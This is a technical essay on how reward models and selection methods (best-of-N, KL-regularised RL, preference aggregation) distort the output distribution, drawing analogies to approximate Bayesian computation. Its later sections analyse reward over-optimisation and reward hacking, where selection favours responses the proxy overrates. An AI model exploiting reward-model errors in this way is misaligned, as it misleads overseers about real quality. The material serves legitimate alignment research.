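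Which rule is best also depends on how distance from the target is measured. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, the base distribution is 0.60 from the target, keeping only polished answers reduces the distance to 0.50, and the best possible rule on polish, which gives 75% polished answers, reduces it to 0.43. The closest match in ABC also depends on the measure when the model is incompatible with the observed statistics. If the score is sufficient, one rule reaches zero distance by every measure.

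### Methods that keep the same proportions

The reachability condition applies to more than explicit filters. Several common methods multiply the base distribution by some function of the score, so they all leave π0(y | r) unchanged:

| Method | What multiplies π0(y), up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Threshold at c | 1 if r ≥ c, otherwise 0 |
| Best-of-N without ties | F(r)^(N−1) |
| Exponential acceptance | exp(r/β) |
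| KL-regularised reinforcement learning, exact optimum | exp(r/β) |
| T rounds with a fixed rule and exact fitting | a(r)^T |

For best-of-N, the constant is N and F(r) is again the share of base responses that score below r. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use this structure to estimate how good the selected responses are without knowing the probability of any response. They need only its rank among other samples. Their formula also handles tied scores. If F is the share of base responses that score at most r, and F⁻ the share that score strictly less, the multiplying factor is

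(F^N − (F⁻)^N) / (F − F⁻)

They derive it for the case where only identical responses can tie, but it also holds when different responses tie, if ties are broken at random. In the polish example, best-of-2 multiplies the probability of polished answers by 1.7 and of plain ones by 0.7, so 51% of answers are polished, almost exactly as under the best rule. The factor can never exceed N, so best-of-16 can't make any response more than 16 times as probable, even if the target distribution requires a larger increase.

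Exponential acceptance and KL-regularised reinforcement learning both target the posterior that Korbak and colleagues derived. For acceptance to sample from it exactly, the r_max in the acceptance rule must be at least as high as every possible reward, according to a known lemma restated in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025).

A second lemma from Anil and colleagues shows that, for any acceptance rule a(r), the accepted distribution is the exact optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning on the reshaped reward β log a(r). For best-of-N, this reward is β(N − 1) log F(r). Switching between these methods can therefore change the acceptance error but not the insufficiency error.

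The form of the penalty doesn't matter much either. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, note that two responses with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio at any β. They also show that when the KL penalty is reversed, the optimum multiplies π0(y) by β/(Λ − r(y)) for responses that the base model can give, where Λ is a constant above the highest reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses an objective that also depends on how a response ranks among the trained model's own outputs. The optimal density of scores is again the base density times a function of the score.

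Repeating the selection does not help if the score stays the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which a model generates K candidates, a chooser picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next model trains on the picks. If each model fits the distribution of picks exactly, each round multiplies the density by a function of r. The paper proves that the model converges to the initial model restricted to its highest reward level, provided the initial model gives that level positive probability. In the limit of large K, t rounds have the same effect as KL-regularised reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) obtains the same limit when it ignores differences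 between individual preferences. In the polish example, the loop would end with only polished answers, and honesty would approach but never exceed 67%.

An acceptance rule is exempt from the condition only if it uses information besides the score. Anil and colleagues give an example from molecule generation, where they want to avoid duplicates. Their rule rejects unstable molecules and keeps one copy of each stable structure, so a molecule's acceptance probability depends on how many copies are in the batch as well as on its score.

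### The cost of exact acceptance

The exponential rule can be exact but impractical, because the highest possible reward may be far above typical ones. If rewards divided by β lie between −B and B, exact rejection sampling of whole responses can require up to e^(2B) draws for each accepted response (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*). For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 485 million draws. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the probability ratio of two responses by about 10^43.

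Replacing the maximum reward with a lower baseline, and accepting every candidate that scores above it, reduces the number of queries to the base model. Madhow and colleagues apply this to generators that work in steps, adapting the baseline at each step, and bound the resulting total variation error. In a small two-dimensional experiment, they achieved similar alignment strength to exact rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer queries. If designers apply one fixed baseline to whole responses, the error is purely acceptance error, because acceptance still depends only on the score.

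Another approximation draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Ferbach and colleagues study the same choice rule. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, this approximation's average reward falls short of the exact rule's by at most a fraction M/(M + n), where M + 1 is the average number of draws that exact rejection would need. If exact rejection needs 100 draws on average, this bound is about 50% at n = 100 and falls to 1% at about n = 9,800.

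Drawing more samples in ordinary best-of-N does not bring the output closer to a fixed distribution. Faria and Smith (2025) show in *Sample, Don't Search* that for roughly normal scores, best-of-N resembles the exponential rule with a β that shrinks as N grows. Their formula gives a β of about 0.62 standard deviations of the score at N = 16 and 0.32 at N = 1,024. Their method runs a chain of proposed rewrites, accepting or rejecting each one, and converges to the exponential distribution for a β chosen in advance.

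### Where real training departs from the exact result

A trained model may not reach the optimum of its objective, and it may not keep the base model's proportions among equally scored responses. One reason is that the model may be unable to represent the selected distribution. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which 35% of the base model's sequences do. The trained model predicts the last token from the middle one alone, so it can't directly make the last token match the first.

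All nine passing sequences have the same reward, so the exact optimum keeps their relative probabilities at every β. But the trained model puts 97% of its probability on one sequence at β = 0.1, and 99.6% on the same sequence at β = 0.01. Its total variation distance from the filtered base model settles near 0.67, although a model with the same restriction could get within about 0.37.

Fine-tuning on filtered samples fails differently. It makes the accepted responses as probable as possible under the model, which amounts to minimising KL(accepted ‖ model). In Dymetman's example, the best such fit covers the passing sequences much better, but only 39% of its outputs pass. That is barely above the base model's pass rate, even though every sequence in the filtered data passes.

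The optimisation path can also make the trained model depart from the intended distribution. When Dymetman lets the model condition on both earlier tokens, the model can represent the filtered distribution exactly. Training from the base model with a small β still collapses, because the early steps push the model towards a few passing sequences. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β substantially reduces the collapse.

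Without a KL penalty, the objective does not ask for the base proportions in the first place. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that every distribution over correct answers is then optimal, including one that always gives the same answer. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse which of these gradient training favours. They consider a model that chooses directly among outcomes, with probabilities p set by a softmax (which turns a list of numbers into probabilities). Let A_i be how far outcome i's reward exceeds the current average. Then during training

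d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i A_i − p_j A_j

If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more probable one gains on the other. In the polish example, honest, polished answers would gain on wrong, polished ones only because the base model gives the honest kind twice as often. The score doesn't contribute to this improvement, and if the wrong kind had been more common, it would have gained instead.

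Some researchers change the proportions deliberately. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the distribution proportional to reward a fixed point of training. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) proves a continuous version of this result. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward of every response above a quality threshold by its log probability under the base model, so that all such responses are equally probable at the optimum. These methods can preserve variety among good responses, but they can't distinguish good responses from bad ones with equal rewards. With polish as the reward for the four kinds of answer, either method would make polished honest answers and polished wrong answers equally common. Half of the answers would be honest, compared with 67% under a simple filter.

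### One threshold for many prompts

Applying a single threshold to responses from many prompts introduces another error. The earlier argument still holds within each prompt, but prompts whose responses pass more often take up more of the accepted data. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and 50% of responses to the first pass and 5% of responses to the second. Responses to the first prompt then make up 91% of the accepted data. If the designers intended an equal mix, this shift adds 0.55 nats to the distance between the intended and accepted distributions of prompt-response pairs.

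If the accepted responses become training data, a sufficiently flexible model could still learn the right distribution for each prompt, since it only has to predict responses given prompts. But the second prompt has a tenth as many examples, so a model with limited capacity fits the first prompt better. Faria and Smith argue more generally that training a single model to cover all prompts gives up accuracy on individual prompts for a good average.

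The pass rates may not even reflect quality. Liu and colleagues rearrange the formula for the KL-regularised optimum to show what a reward equals if that optimum is the target:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π0(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt. The first term is a one-to-one function of the density ratio, so the reward is sufficient within each prompt. The second term varies between prompts, so the same reward can correspond to different density ratios for different prompts. The arbitrary constants in learned scores have the same effect. Under a shared exponential rule with β = 0.5, adding 1 to one prompt's scores makes its responses e² (about 7.4) times as likely to pass, as long as no acceptance probability reaches one.

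Taking the same number of responses from each prompt restores the prompt mix but doesn't equalise quality. By Dymetman's formulas for pass-or-fail rewards, a β of about 0.46 raises the share of passing responses to 90% if it starts at 50%, but only to 50% if it starts at 10%. He makes this point about base models of different strength, and it applies equally to easy and hard prompts. He suggests choosing the intended pass rate and deriving β from it, which requires an estimate of the base pass rate.

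### Average quality or a distribution?

Many designers would say they have no target distribution in mind and just want responses to be good on average. That goal requires much less of a score. Let Q(y) be the true quality of response y, and let m(r) be the average of Q over base responses with score r. Average quality after selection is the average of m(r) over the scores of accepted responses, so differences in quality between responses with the same score average out.

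*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives an exact version for best-of-N with continuous scores. The winner's quality has the same distribution as the quality found at a score percentile drawn from a Beta(N, 1) distribution. The mean of this distribution is N/(N + 1), so at N = 16 the winner is at the 94th percentile on average. Raising N improves average quality if m(r) keeps rising towards the top of the score range, but Schweisthal and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics problems can peak and then fall as N increases.

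A score can therefore be useful even when it is far from sufficient. In the polish example, m(r) is two thirds for polished answers and two sevenths for plain ones, so keeping only polished answers gives the highest average honesty. However, that rule's KL divergence from the target is infinite, and the rule that minimises the divergence produces only 48% honest answers. Keeping only polished answers suits designers who want the highest average honesty, but a designer who wants both polished and plain honest answers needs a better score.

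Average quality still has limits as a goal. No acceptance rule based only on polish can make more than 67% of accepted answers honest, because that is the highest value of m(r). The average also depends on how designers weigh different failures. Keeping only polished answers raises the share of wrong, polished answers from 10% to 33%, and these may mislead people more than wrong, plain ones do. If an honest answer is worth 1, a wrong, plain answer 0 and a wrong, polished answer −v, the filter lowers average quality when v exceeds 8/7, which someone measuring only the share of honest answers would miss.

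A distribution matters more when the accepted responses will train another model, or when people need different kinds of good answer. The average gives no reason to preserve this variety, since a model that always gives one excellent answer scores as well as a model with many. Designers often add a KL penalty to discourage such collapse, and in doing so they choose a target distribution after all. If Q is what they really want to maximise, the optimum is

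π*(y) = π0(y) exp(Q(y)/β) / Z

The density ratio now depends on y only through Q(y), so the reward model is sufficient if its score determines true quality. If the quality of equally scored responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the insufficiency error is σ²/(2β²). With σ = 0.5, the error is 0.125 nats at β = 1 and 12.5 nats at β = 0.1. Designers who use a smaller β to favour quality more strongly therefore need a score that measures quality more accurately.

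## What does a reward model trained on preferences leave out?

A reward model condenses many people's choices into one number per response, which is a kind of average. The posterior mean, a well-studied statistic in approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), is also an average. It is the best statistic for estimating a parameter but can be useless for recovering the parameter's distribution.

### The posterior mean as a summary statistic

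*Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Fearnhead and Prangle, 2010) proves that, at zero tolerance, the statistic that gives the most accurate parameter estimates is the posterior mean E(θ | D), the average value of θ given the full data. Accuracy here is measured by quadratic loss, the squared difference between an estimate and the true value. ABC's estimate averages the posterior means of all data sets that share the observed statistic. If the statistic is the posterior mean, those data sets all have the same posterior mean, so averaging doesn't change it. This approach also needs only one statistic per unknown parameter, which keeps the acceptance rate up.

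Nobody can calculate the posterior mean in a problem that calls for ABC, so their method, *semi-automatic ABC*, estimates it:

1. Run a rough ABC analysis to find the plausible range of each parameter. (Analysts with an informative prior can skip this.)
2. Draw many parameter values from that range and simulate a data set with each.
3. Fit a regression that predicts each parameter from features of the simulated data.
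4. Run ABC with the regression's predictions as the summary statistics.

The analyst still has to choose the features in step 3. *Bayesian Computational Tools* (2013) rates this approach as the most accomplished work on choosing statistics at the time, but considers the choice of starting statistics an open question.

Fearnhead and Prangle deliberately give up on approximating the whole posterior. *Minimising the Expected Posterior Entropy Yields Optimal Summary Statistics* (Hoffmann and Onnela, 2022) shows how much this can lose. Its example uses four observations from a normal distribution with mean zero and precision (the reciprocal of the variance) |θ|, where θ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The data are informative about the size of θ but not its sign, so the posterior has two mirror-image peaks, and its mean is zero whatever the observations are. ABC with the posterior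 mean as its summary statistic therefore accepts every simulation and returns the prior. The theorem still holds, because zero is the best point estimate under quadratic loss. But the average squared observation is sufficient and would give the exact posterior.

Hoffmann and Onnela instead choose the statistic that minimises the average KL divergence from the posterior given the full data to the posterior given the statistic. This is similar to minimising the insufficiency error.

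### How far a reward model resembles it

Fitting a reward model resembles step 3, but with a language model's internal features instead of the analyst's. The resemblance would be close if raters scored responses on a numerical scale and developers fitted the reward model to those scores by least squares. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that such a fit converges to the average score over all *hidden context*, their term for anything, such as the rater's identity, that affects raters' judgements but is missing from the model's input.

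For a given acceptance rate, accepting the responses with the highest reward maximizes the average rating. But the reward is itself an average, like the posterior mean, so it doesn't measure how much ratings vary. A response that every rater gives 5 out of 10 gets the same reward as one that half of them give 0 and half give 10. Designers who want to avoid responses that many people hate can't use the reward to tell these two apart.

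Reward models differ from summary statistics in ABC in other ways too. In ABC, the simulator supplies the true θ for every training example, whereas a rater can be wrong about a response. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons, so the resulting scores are not average ratings.

### Raters who disagree

The *Borda count* is a voting rule that scores candidates by how many others they rank above on each ballot. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative from the comparison set. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by this score if it is trained on unlimited comparisons and can assign any reward to each response.

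Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C in that order, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If each pair comes up equally often, the fitted rewards (setting C's to zero) are:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

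B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a two-step proof that ranking responses by reward is the same as ranking them by average win rate. Where the derivative of the training loss is zero, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the response's reward, so the two rankings must agree. Predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong, and here the fitted model gives A a 42% chance of beating B instead of 60%.

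Whether this is a fault depends on what designers want. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrow majority supports, and critics object that it rewards blandness. Developers can also change the rule unintentionally. Many replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority choice before training, and the reward model then ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win, which puts A first.

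The ranking also depends on the other candidates. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. With C and a near-copy of C, B's Borda score rises to 0.80 while A's stays at 0.60. Candidates usually come from a language model, which may produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the reward can partly reflect how often the model repeats itself. Similarly, how informative an ABC statistic is depends on the prior. In another of Hoffmann and Onnela's examples, the sample mean carries 0.98 nats of information about the parameter under one prior and 0.02 under another.

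Comparisons also omit how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users find other content 1 point more useful, and 20% find the grant information 10 points more useful. The grant information is better by 1.2 points on average but loses 80% of comparisons. A fit to comparisons therefore ranks it last, although a least-squares fit to numerical ratings would rank it first.

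Developers can't tell indifference from disagreement if each rater makes only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues point out that two responses will each win half the time if everyone is indifferent between them, but also if half the population strongly prefers one and half strongly prefers the other. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell these cases apart.

Disagreement can come from different instructions as well as different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues study a data set in which raters judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The instruction the raters followed is the hidden context, and a single reward combines the two standards.

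### One rater with limited attention

Similar distortions can arise even if everyone agrees. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, supposes that each response has a considered value, the one a rater would give after taking in everything relevant, but that raters notice some differences more easily than others. The log odds of choosing response i over response j are then

ℓ_ij = β_ij (R_i − R_j) + η_ij

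where R is the considered value, β_ij is the attention that the pair receives, and η_ij is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the tidier format. (This β is unrelated to the one in the exponential acceptance rule.)

A scalar reward can reproduce these choices exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, because (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) is always zero. In Xing's example, A, B and C have considered values of 2, 1 and 0, with no defaults. Raters easily notice what is wrong with C when they compare it with B, but mostly miss it when comparing it with A. At one setting, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The log odds around the loop add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no scalar reward can match them exactly. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, even though the majority is right about every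 pair.

These win rates are almost the same as those of the disagreeing raters above. Developers who see only the totals therefore can't tell whether people have different values or share the same ones and overlook the same flaw. Xing proves more generally that comparison probabilities alone, however many there are, cannot separate value, attention and defaults. An even split may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that nobody noticed. Even when attention is known, halving it roughly quadruples the minimum number of comparisons needed to tell which response is better, and at zero attention no number is enough.

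A scalar reward can also fit the choices perfectly and still be wrong. If attention is constant at β and the default favours each response by a fixed amount b_i, the reward βR_i + b_i reproduces every choice. If b_i is a bonus for polish, this is a version of the polish problem from the earlier example, and the loop test would not detect it.

Xing applied the loop test to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, the part of the log odds that no scalar can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The effect is real but tiny, since after a correction for noise the best scalar loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. Limited attention may not be the cause of the misfit, because the items are whole models and the votes combine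 many people and prompts. The size of the misfit also does not show how much of the scalar is a shared default.

### What the representation merges

The reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the response, φ(y), so two responses with the same representation must get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the resulting error in two. Let p be the true probability that raters prefer one response to another, and let p_φ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the reward model. The *excess loss*, the amount by which the training loss exceeds that of perfect predictions, is then exactly

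average KL(p ‖ p_φ) + average KL(p_φ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′)))

The first term, the *embedding loss*, comes from merging responses that raters distinguish. The second, the *agreement cost*, comes from forcing the remaining preferences onto one scale.

Their example has three responses in a cycle, where y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each two thirds of the time. A representation with a single binary feature merges y₁ and y₃. Since y₁ usually beats y₂ and y₃ usually loses to it, the merged pair appears evenly matched with y₂. The embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison of different responses, and the agreement cost is zero. Adding a second feature separates all three responses and removes the embedding loss. But a scalar fits a symmetrical cycle best by scoring all three equally, so the agreement cost becomes 0.057 nats.

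The finer representation has moved error from one term to the other without changing the total. In general, adding detail to a representation can't raise the lowest achievable total, because every reward the coarser one permitted is still allowed. Dong and colleagues still find that the total is often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, on synthetic data and on people's preferences among jokes and types of sushi. Where each step only adds detail, as in their synthetic test, such a minimum must come from the fitting procedure or from limits on the scores. Their results are good evidence that finer representations expose more conflict, but weaker evidence that developers should prefer coarser ones.

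Merging is the more serious problem for selection. In the polish example, a representation that omits honesty gives honest and wrong answers the same score, so selection can't separate them. The excess loss measures how well the reward predicts choices, so if raters also overlook honesty, it can be zero while the insufficiency error is large.

Sharing parameters between responses can even override unanimous judgements. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted reward can rank a response below one that every rater liked less. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the comparisons that dominate the fit can reverse the ranking of the unanimous pair.

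### Matching a distribution of preferences

Optimisation can lose information about preferences even if the reward is exactly right. Suppose 60% of people would rather have a model suggest coffee than tea, and the base model suggests tea 90% of the time. A perfect Bradley–Terry reward puts coffee 0.41 points above tea. At β = 1, KL-regularised reinforcement learning multiplies the base odds of coffee, which are 1 to 9, by 1.5, so the model suggests coffee 14% of the time. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which gives 87%. Some β in between gives 60%, but that β depends on the base odds, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

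In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which a minority preference almost disappears from the output. They found conditions that favour collapse in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Of two responses sampled for the same prompt, one often had nearly all of their combined probability under the base model, possibly because longer responses are less probable.

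They propose a different target, in which the frequency of each response matches its support under the reward model:

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

To find a training objective with this optimum, they add an unknown regulariser R(π) to the reward and maximise Σ π_i [r_i + R(π_i)]. At the optimum, r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) must be the same for every response. The target also requires r_i = log π_i plus a constant, which leaves

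R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant

The solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. Its average is the entropy of the model's output, so the penalty for diverging from the base model becomes a bonus for varied output.

Selecting on the reward r(y) alone generally can't produce a target distribution proportional to exp(r(y)). The ratio of the target density to the base model's density, π0(y), is proportional to exp(r(y))/π0(y), so two responses with equal rewards need different acceptance probabilities if the base model generates them at different frequencies. Even a score that represents preferences perfectly therefore isn't enough to reproduce those preferences as a distribution, unless the acceptance rule also uses π0(y).

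The target gives equal weight to equally good responses, not to equally popular opinions. If a model can suggest coffee in nine ways and tea in one, and people like all ten responses equally, it will suggest coffee 90% of the time. There are also far more meaningless strings than sensible ones, and the reward model may score them inaccurately. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the entropy bonus, its perplexity, which is lower for more natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. They therefore applied the bonus only to responses that are reasonably probable under the base model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

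In the 2024 experiments, this version reduced the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method therefore moved the output towards the reward model, but the metric includes no new human judgements, so any error in the reward model carries over. In the OPT-1.3B run with the lowest divergence, perplexity rose slightly, from 6.81 to 7.08, and responses became about twice as long.

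### What more comparisons would fix

Real reward models learn from limited data, so part of their error is estimation error, which shrinks as developers collect more comparisons. Accuracy on held-out choices is a poor guide to how much estimation error remains. In the Borda example, someone who knew every win rate exactly could predict only 73% of individual choices, which happens to be the accuracy that Liu, Zhao and colleagues report for their reward model on summaries. The fitted scalar ranks B above A, so it would predict 67% of choices even with unlimited data.

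The Borda ranking, the attention results and the loss of agreement all assume that the win rates are known exactly, so larger data sets won't remove these problems. Some of the loss comes from the comparisons themselves and would occur with any model. Halpern and colleagues report bounds for raters whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who follow the Bradley–Terry model with sharpness η, where a larger η means more consistent choices. For large η, the best response can have at least about η times the average utility of the response with the highest Borda score. No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a factor below about η/2, whether or not it uses a scalar reward.

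None of these losses applies to every possible scalar. For a fixed target distribution, the density ratio between the target and the base model is always sufficient, even when preferences form a cycle. Halpern and colleagues describe *maximal lotteries*, which are distributions over responses that no other distribution beats on average. For the symmetrical cycle above, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. If the base model produces the three responses 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, selection can reach that distribution using scores of 0.67, 1.11 and 1.67. Those scores would predict the raters' choices badly, because they correct for how often the base model produces each response instead of measuring quality. Nothing in standard preference training steers the reward model toward them.

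### A single consistent evaluator

Preference training comes closest to finding a sufficient score when designers want whatever a single, consistent evaluator would approve. If the evaluator approves each response y with a fixed probability q(y), as in the case Pandey and colleagues describe, then q alone is sufficient.

Comparisons can almost supply this score. Xing shows that if the evaluator pays equal attention to every pair and has no defaults, the Bradley–Terry reward equals the considered value, up to a scale and a constant. If the probability of approval also depends only on that value and always rises with it, the reward is a one-to-one function of q and the insufficiency error is zero. Designers would still need some yes-or-no judgements to choose the acceptance rule, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant.

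The argument also applies to the average approval rate across a population, which is still a single number. This average is sufficient if designers want responses that a randomly chosen person would approve, but not if it matters who approves. In the college-admissions example, averaging over all users gives information about the Pell Grant the same score for every student, but designers presumably want the chatbot to mention it more often to students who need it.

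A consistent evaluator can still have poor judgement. An evaluator who reliably approves polished answers without checking them has a well-defined q, and a reward model could learn it perfectly. Selection would then produce exactly the responses this evaluator approves, including polished answers that are wrong.

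## Does stricter selection bring the output closer to the target?

In ABC, a smaller tolerance brings the output closer to a fixed distribution, π(θ | s_obs), as long as the model can reproduce the observed statistic. Raising an alignment threshold generally doesn't bring the output closer to a fixed distribution, because each increase changes which responses are acceptable and moves them further into the tail of the score distribution. An ABC analyst would be doing something similar if they replaced the observed data with a more extreme data set each time they tightened the tolerance.

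A response can pass a strict reward threshold because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so strict selection favors both kinds. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value. How much strict selection improves real quality depends mainly on how the reward model's errors are distributed.

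### Normal errors

Suppose that r = V + X, where V is a response's quality and X is the reward model's error, and that both are independent standard normal variables among base responses. The expected quality of a response with score r is then

E[V | r] = r/2

because quality and error vary equally and so contribute equally to any score on average. The variance of V at a given score is 1/2, however high the score is.

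Keeping the top 1% of responses by score means accepting scores above 3.29. The accepted responses have a mean score of about 3.8, but half of this apparent improvement is error. Their mean quality is about 1.9, compared with 2.7 for the top 1% by quality itself. A higher threshold still always gives higher average quality.

It does not always bring the output closer to the target. Suppose the designers want π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(V/β) with β = 0.5, so that responses in the target have a mean quality of 2 and a mean error of 0. They use an exponential acceptance rule proportional to exp(λr), where a larger λ is stricter. Since exp(λr) = exp(λV) exp(λX), the rule shifts the means of quality and error by the same amount, λ. The KL divergence from the target to the accepted distribution is

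½(2 − λ)² + ½λ²

| Strictness λ | Mean quality | Mean error | Distance from target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no selection) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The insufficiency error is 1 nat in every row, and the rest is acceptance error. A designer who trusted the score would choose λ = 1/β = 2, which would reach the target exactly if the score had no error. With this choice, the accepted responses have exactly the intended distribution of quality, but they are as far from the target as the unselected ones because selection has also raised X. If X is a bonus for length, the responses are as good as intended but much too long.

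### Heavy-tailed errors

Stricter selection can also fail to improve average quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the mean quality of responses scoring above t returns to its base level as t grows, under these conditions:

- Quality V and error X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large.
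- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X. Formally, t^p P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

Under these conditions, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error. A response's quality hardly affects whether it passes, so the accepted responses are of ordinary quality.

If V is standard normal, a short calculation shows how this happens. Let φ be the normal density. The mean quality above the threshold is

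E[V | r ≥ t] = ∫ v φ(v) P(X ≥ t − v) dv / P(r ≥ t)

Since v φ(v) = −φ′(v), integrating by parts turns the numerator into the density of the score at t, f_r(t). So

E[V | r ≥ t] = f_r(t) / P(r ≥ t)

This is the rate at which raising the threshold eliminates the responses that still pass. If scores are normal, the rate grows without limit. If their tail falls like t^(−α), the rate is about α/t, which goes to zero. The next table compares standard normal errors with errors from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls this way with α = 3.

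| Share of responses kept | Mean quality, normal errors | Mean quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.14 |

The larger variance of the heavy-tailed errors (3 instead of 1) doesn't explain the decline. With normal errors of variance 3, mean quality would rise from 1.33 when keeping 1% to 1.98 when keeping 0.01%.

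Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. If V and X are independent, V has no upper bound, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, mean quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. Normal errors satisfy the condition on X. Errors with an exponential tail satisfy neither theorem's condition. With such errors, the mean of a normally distributed V levels off at the tail's rate of decay, by the formula above.

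A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent the problem. Kwa and colleagues show that if base scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high mean score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. It only needs to produce extremely high-scoring responses slightly more often. In the heavy-tailed example, suppose a model gives responses scoring above 1,000 with probability 0.1% and otherwise follows the base distribution. This raises the mean score by about 1.5 with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats, but quality barely improves.

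Their tests suggest that real reward models mostly have lighter tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the scores were approximately normal. Starling 7B-alpha, a larger reward model, also gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat, although its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate unusually highly. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would be a very inefficient exploit, because it would raise the mean reward by only about 0.02 while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence. But sampling provides little information about the extreme tail, and a light-tailed score is only indirect evidence of light-tailed error.

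Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the score is unbiased at every level of quality. The error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. At a high threshold, nearly all passing responses are mediocre ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of mean quality as 0, but it is actually 1, because selection favours the upper end of the range. Either way, light-tailed errors no longer guarantee that quality keeps rising.

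### Experiments with a known judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the usual way to measure this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and then optimised responses against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern now called *reward over-optimisation*. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality explains the fall, since the reward models they tested had light tails.

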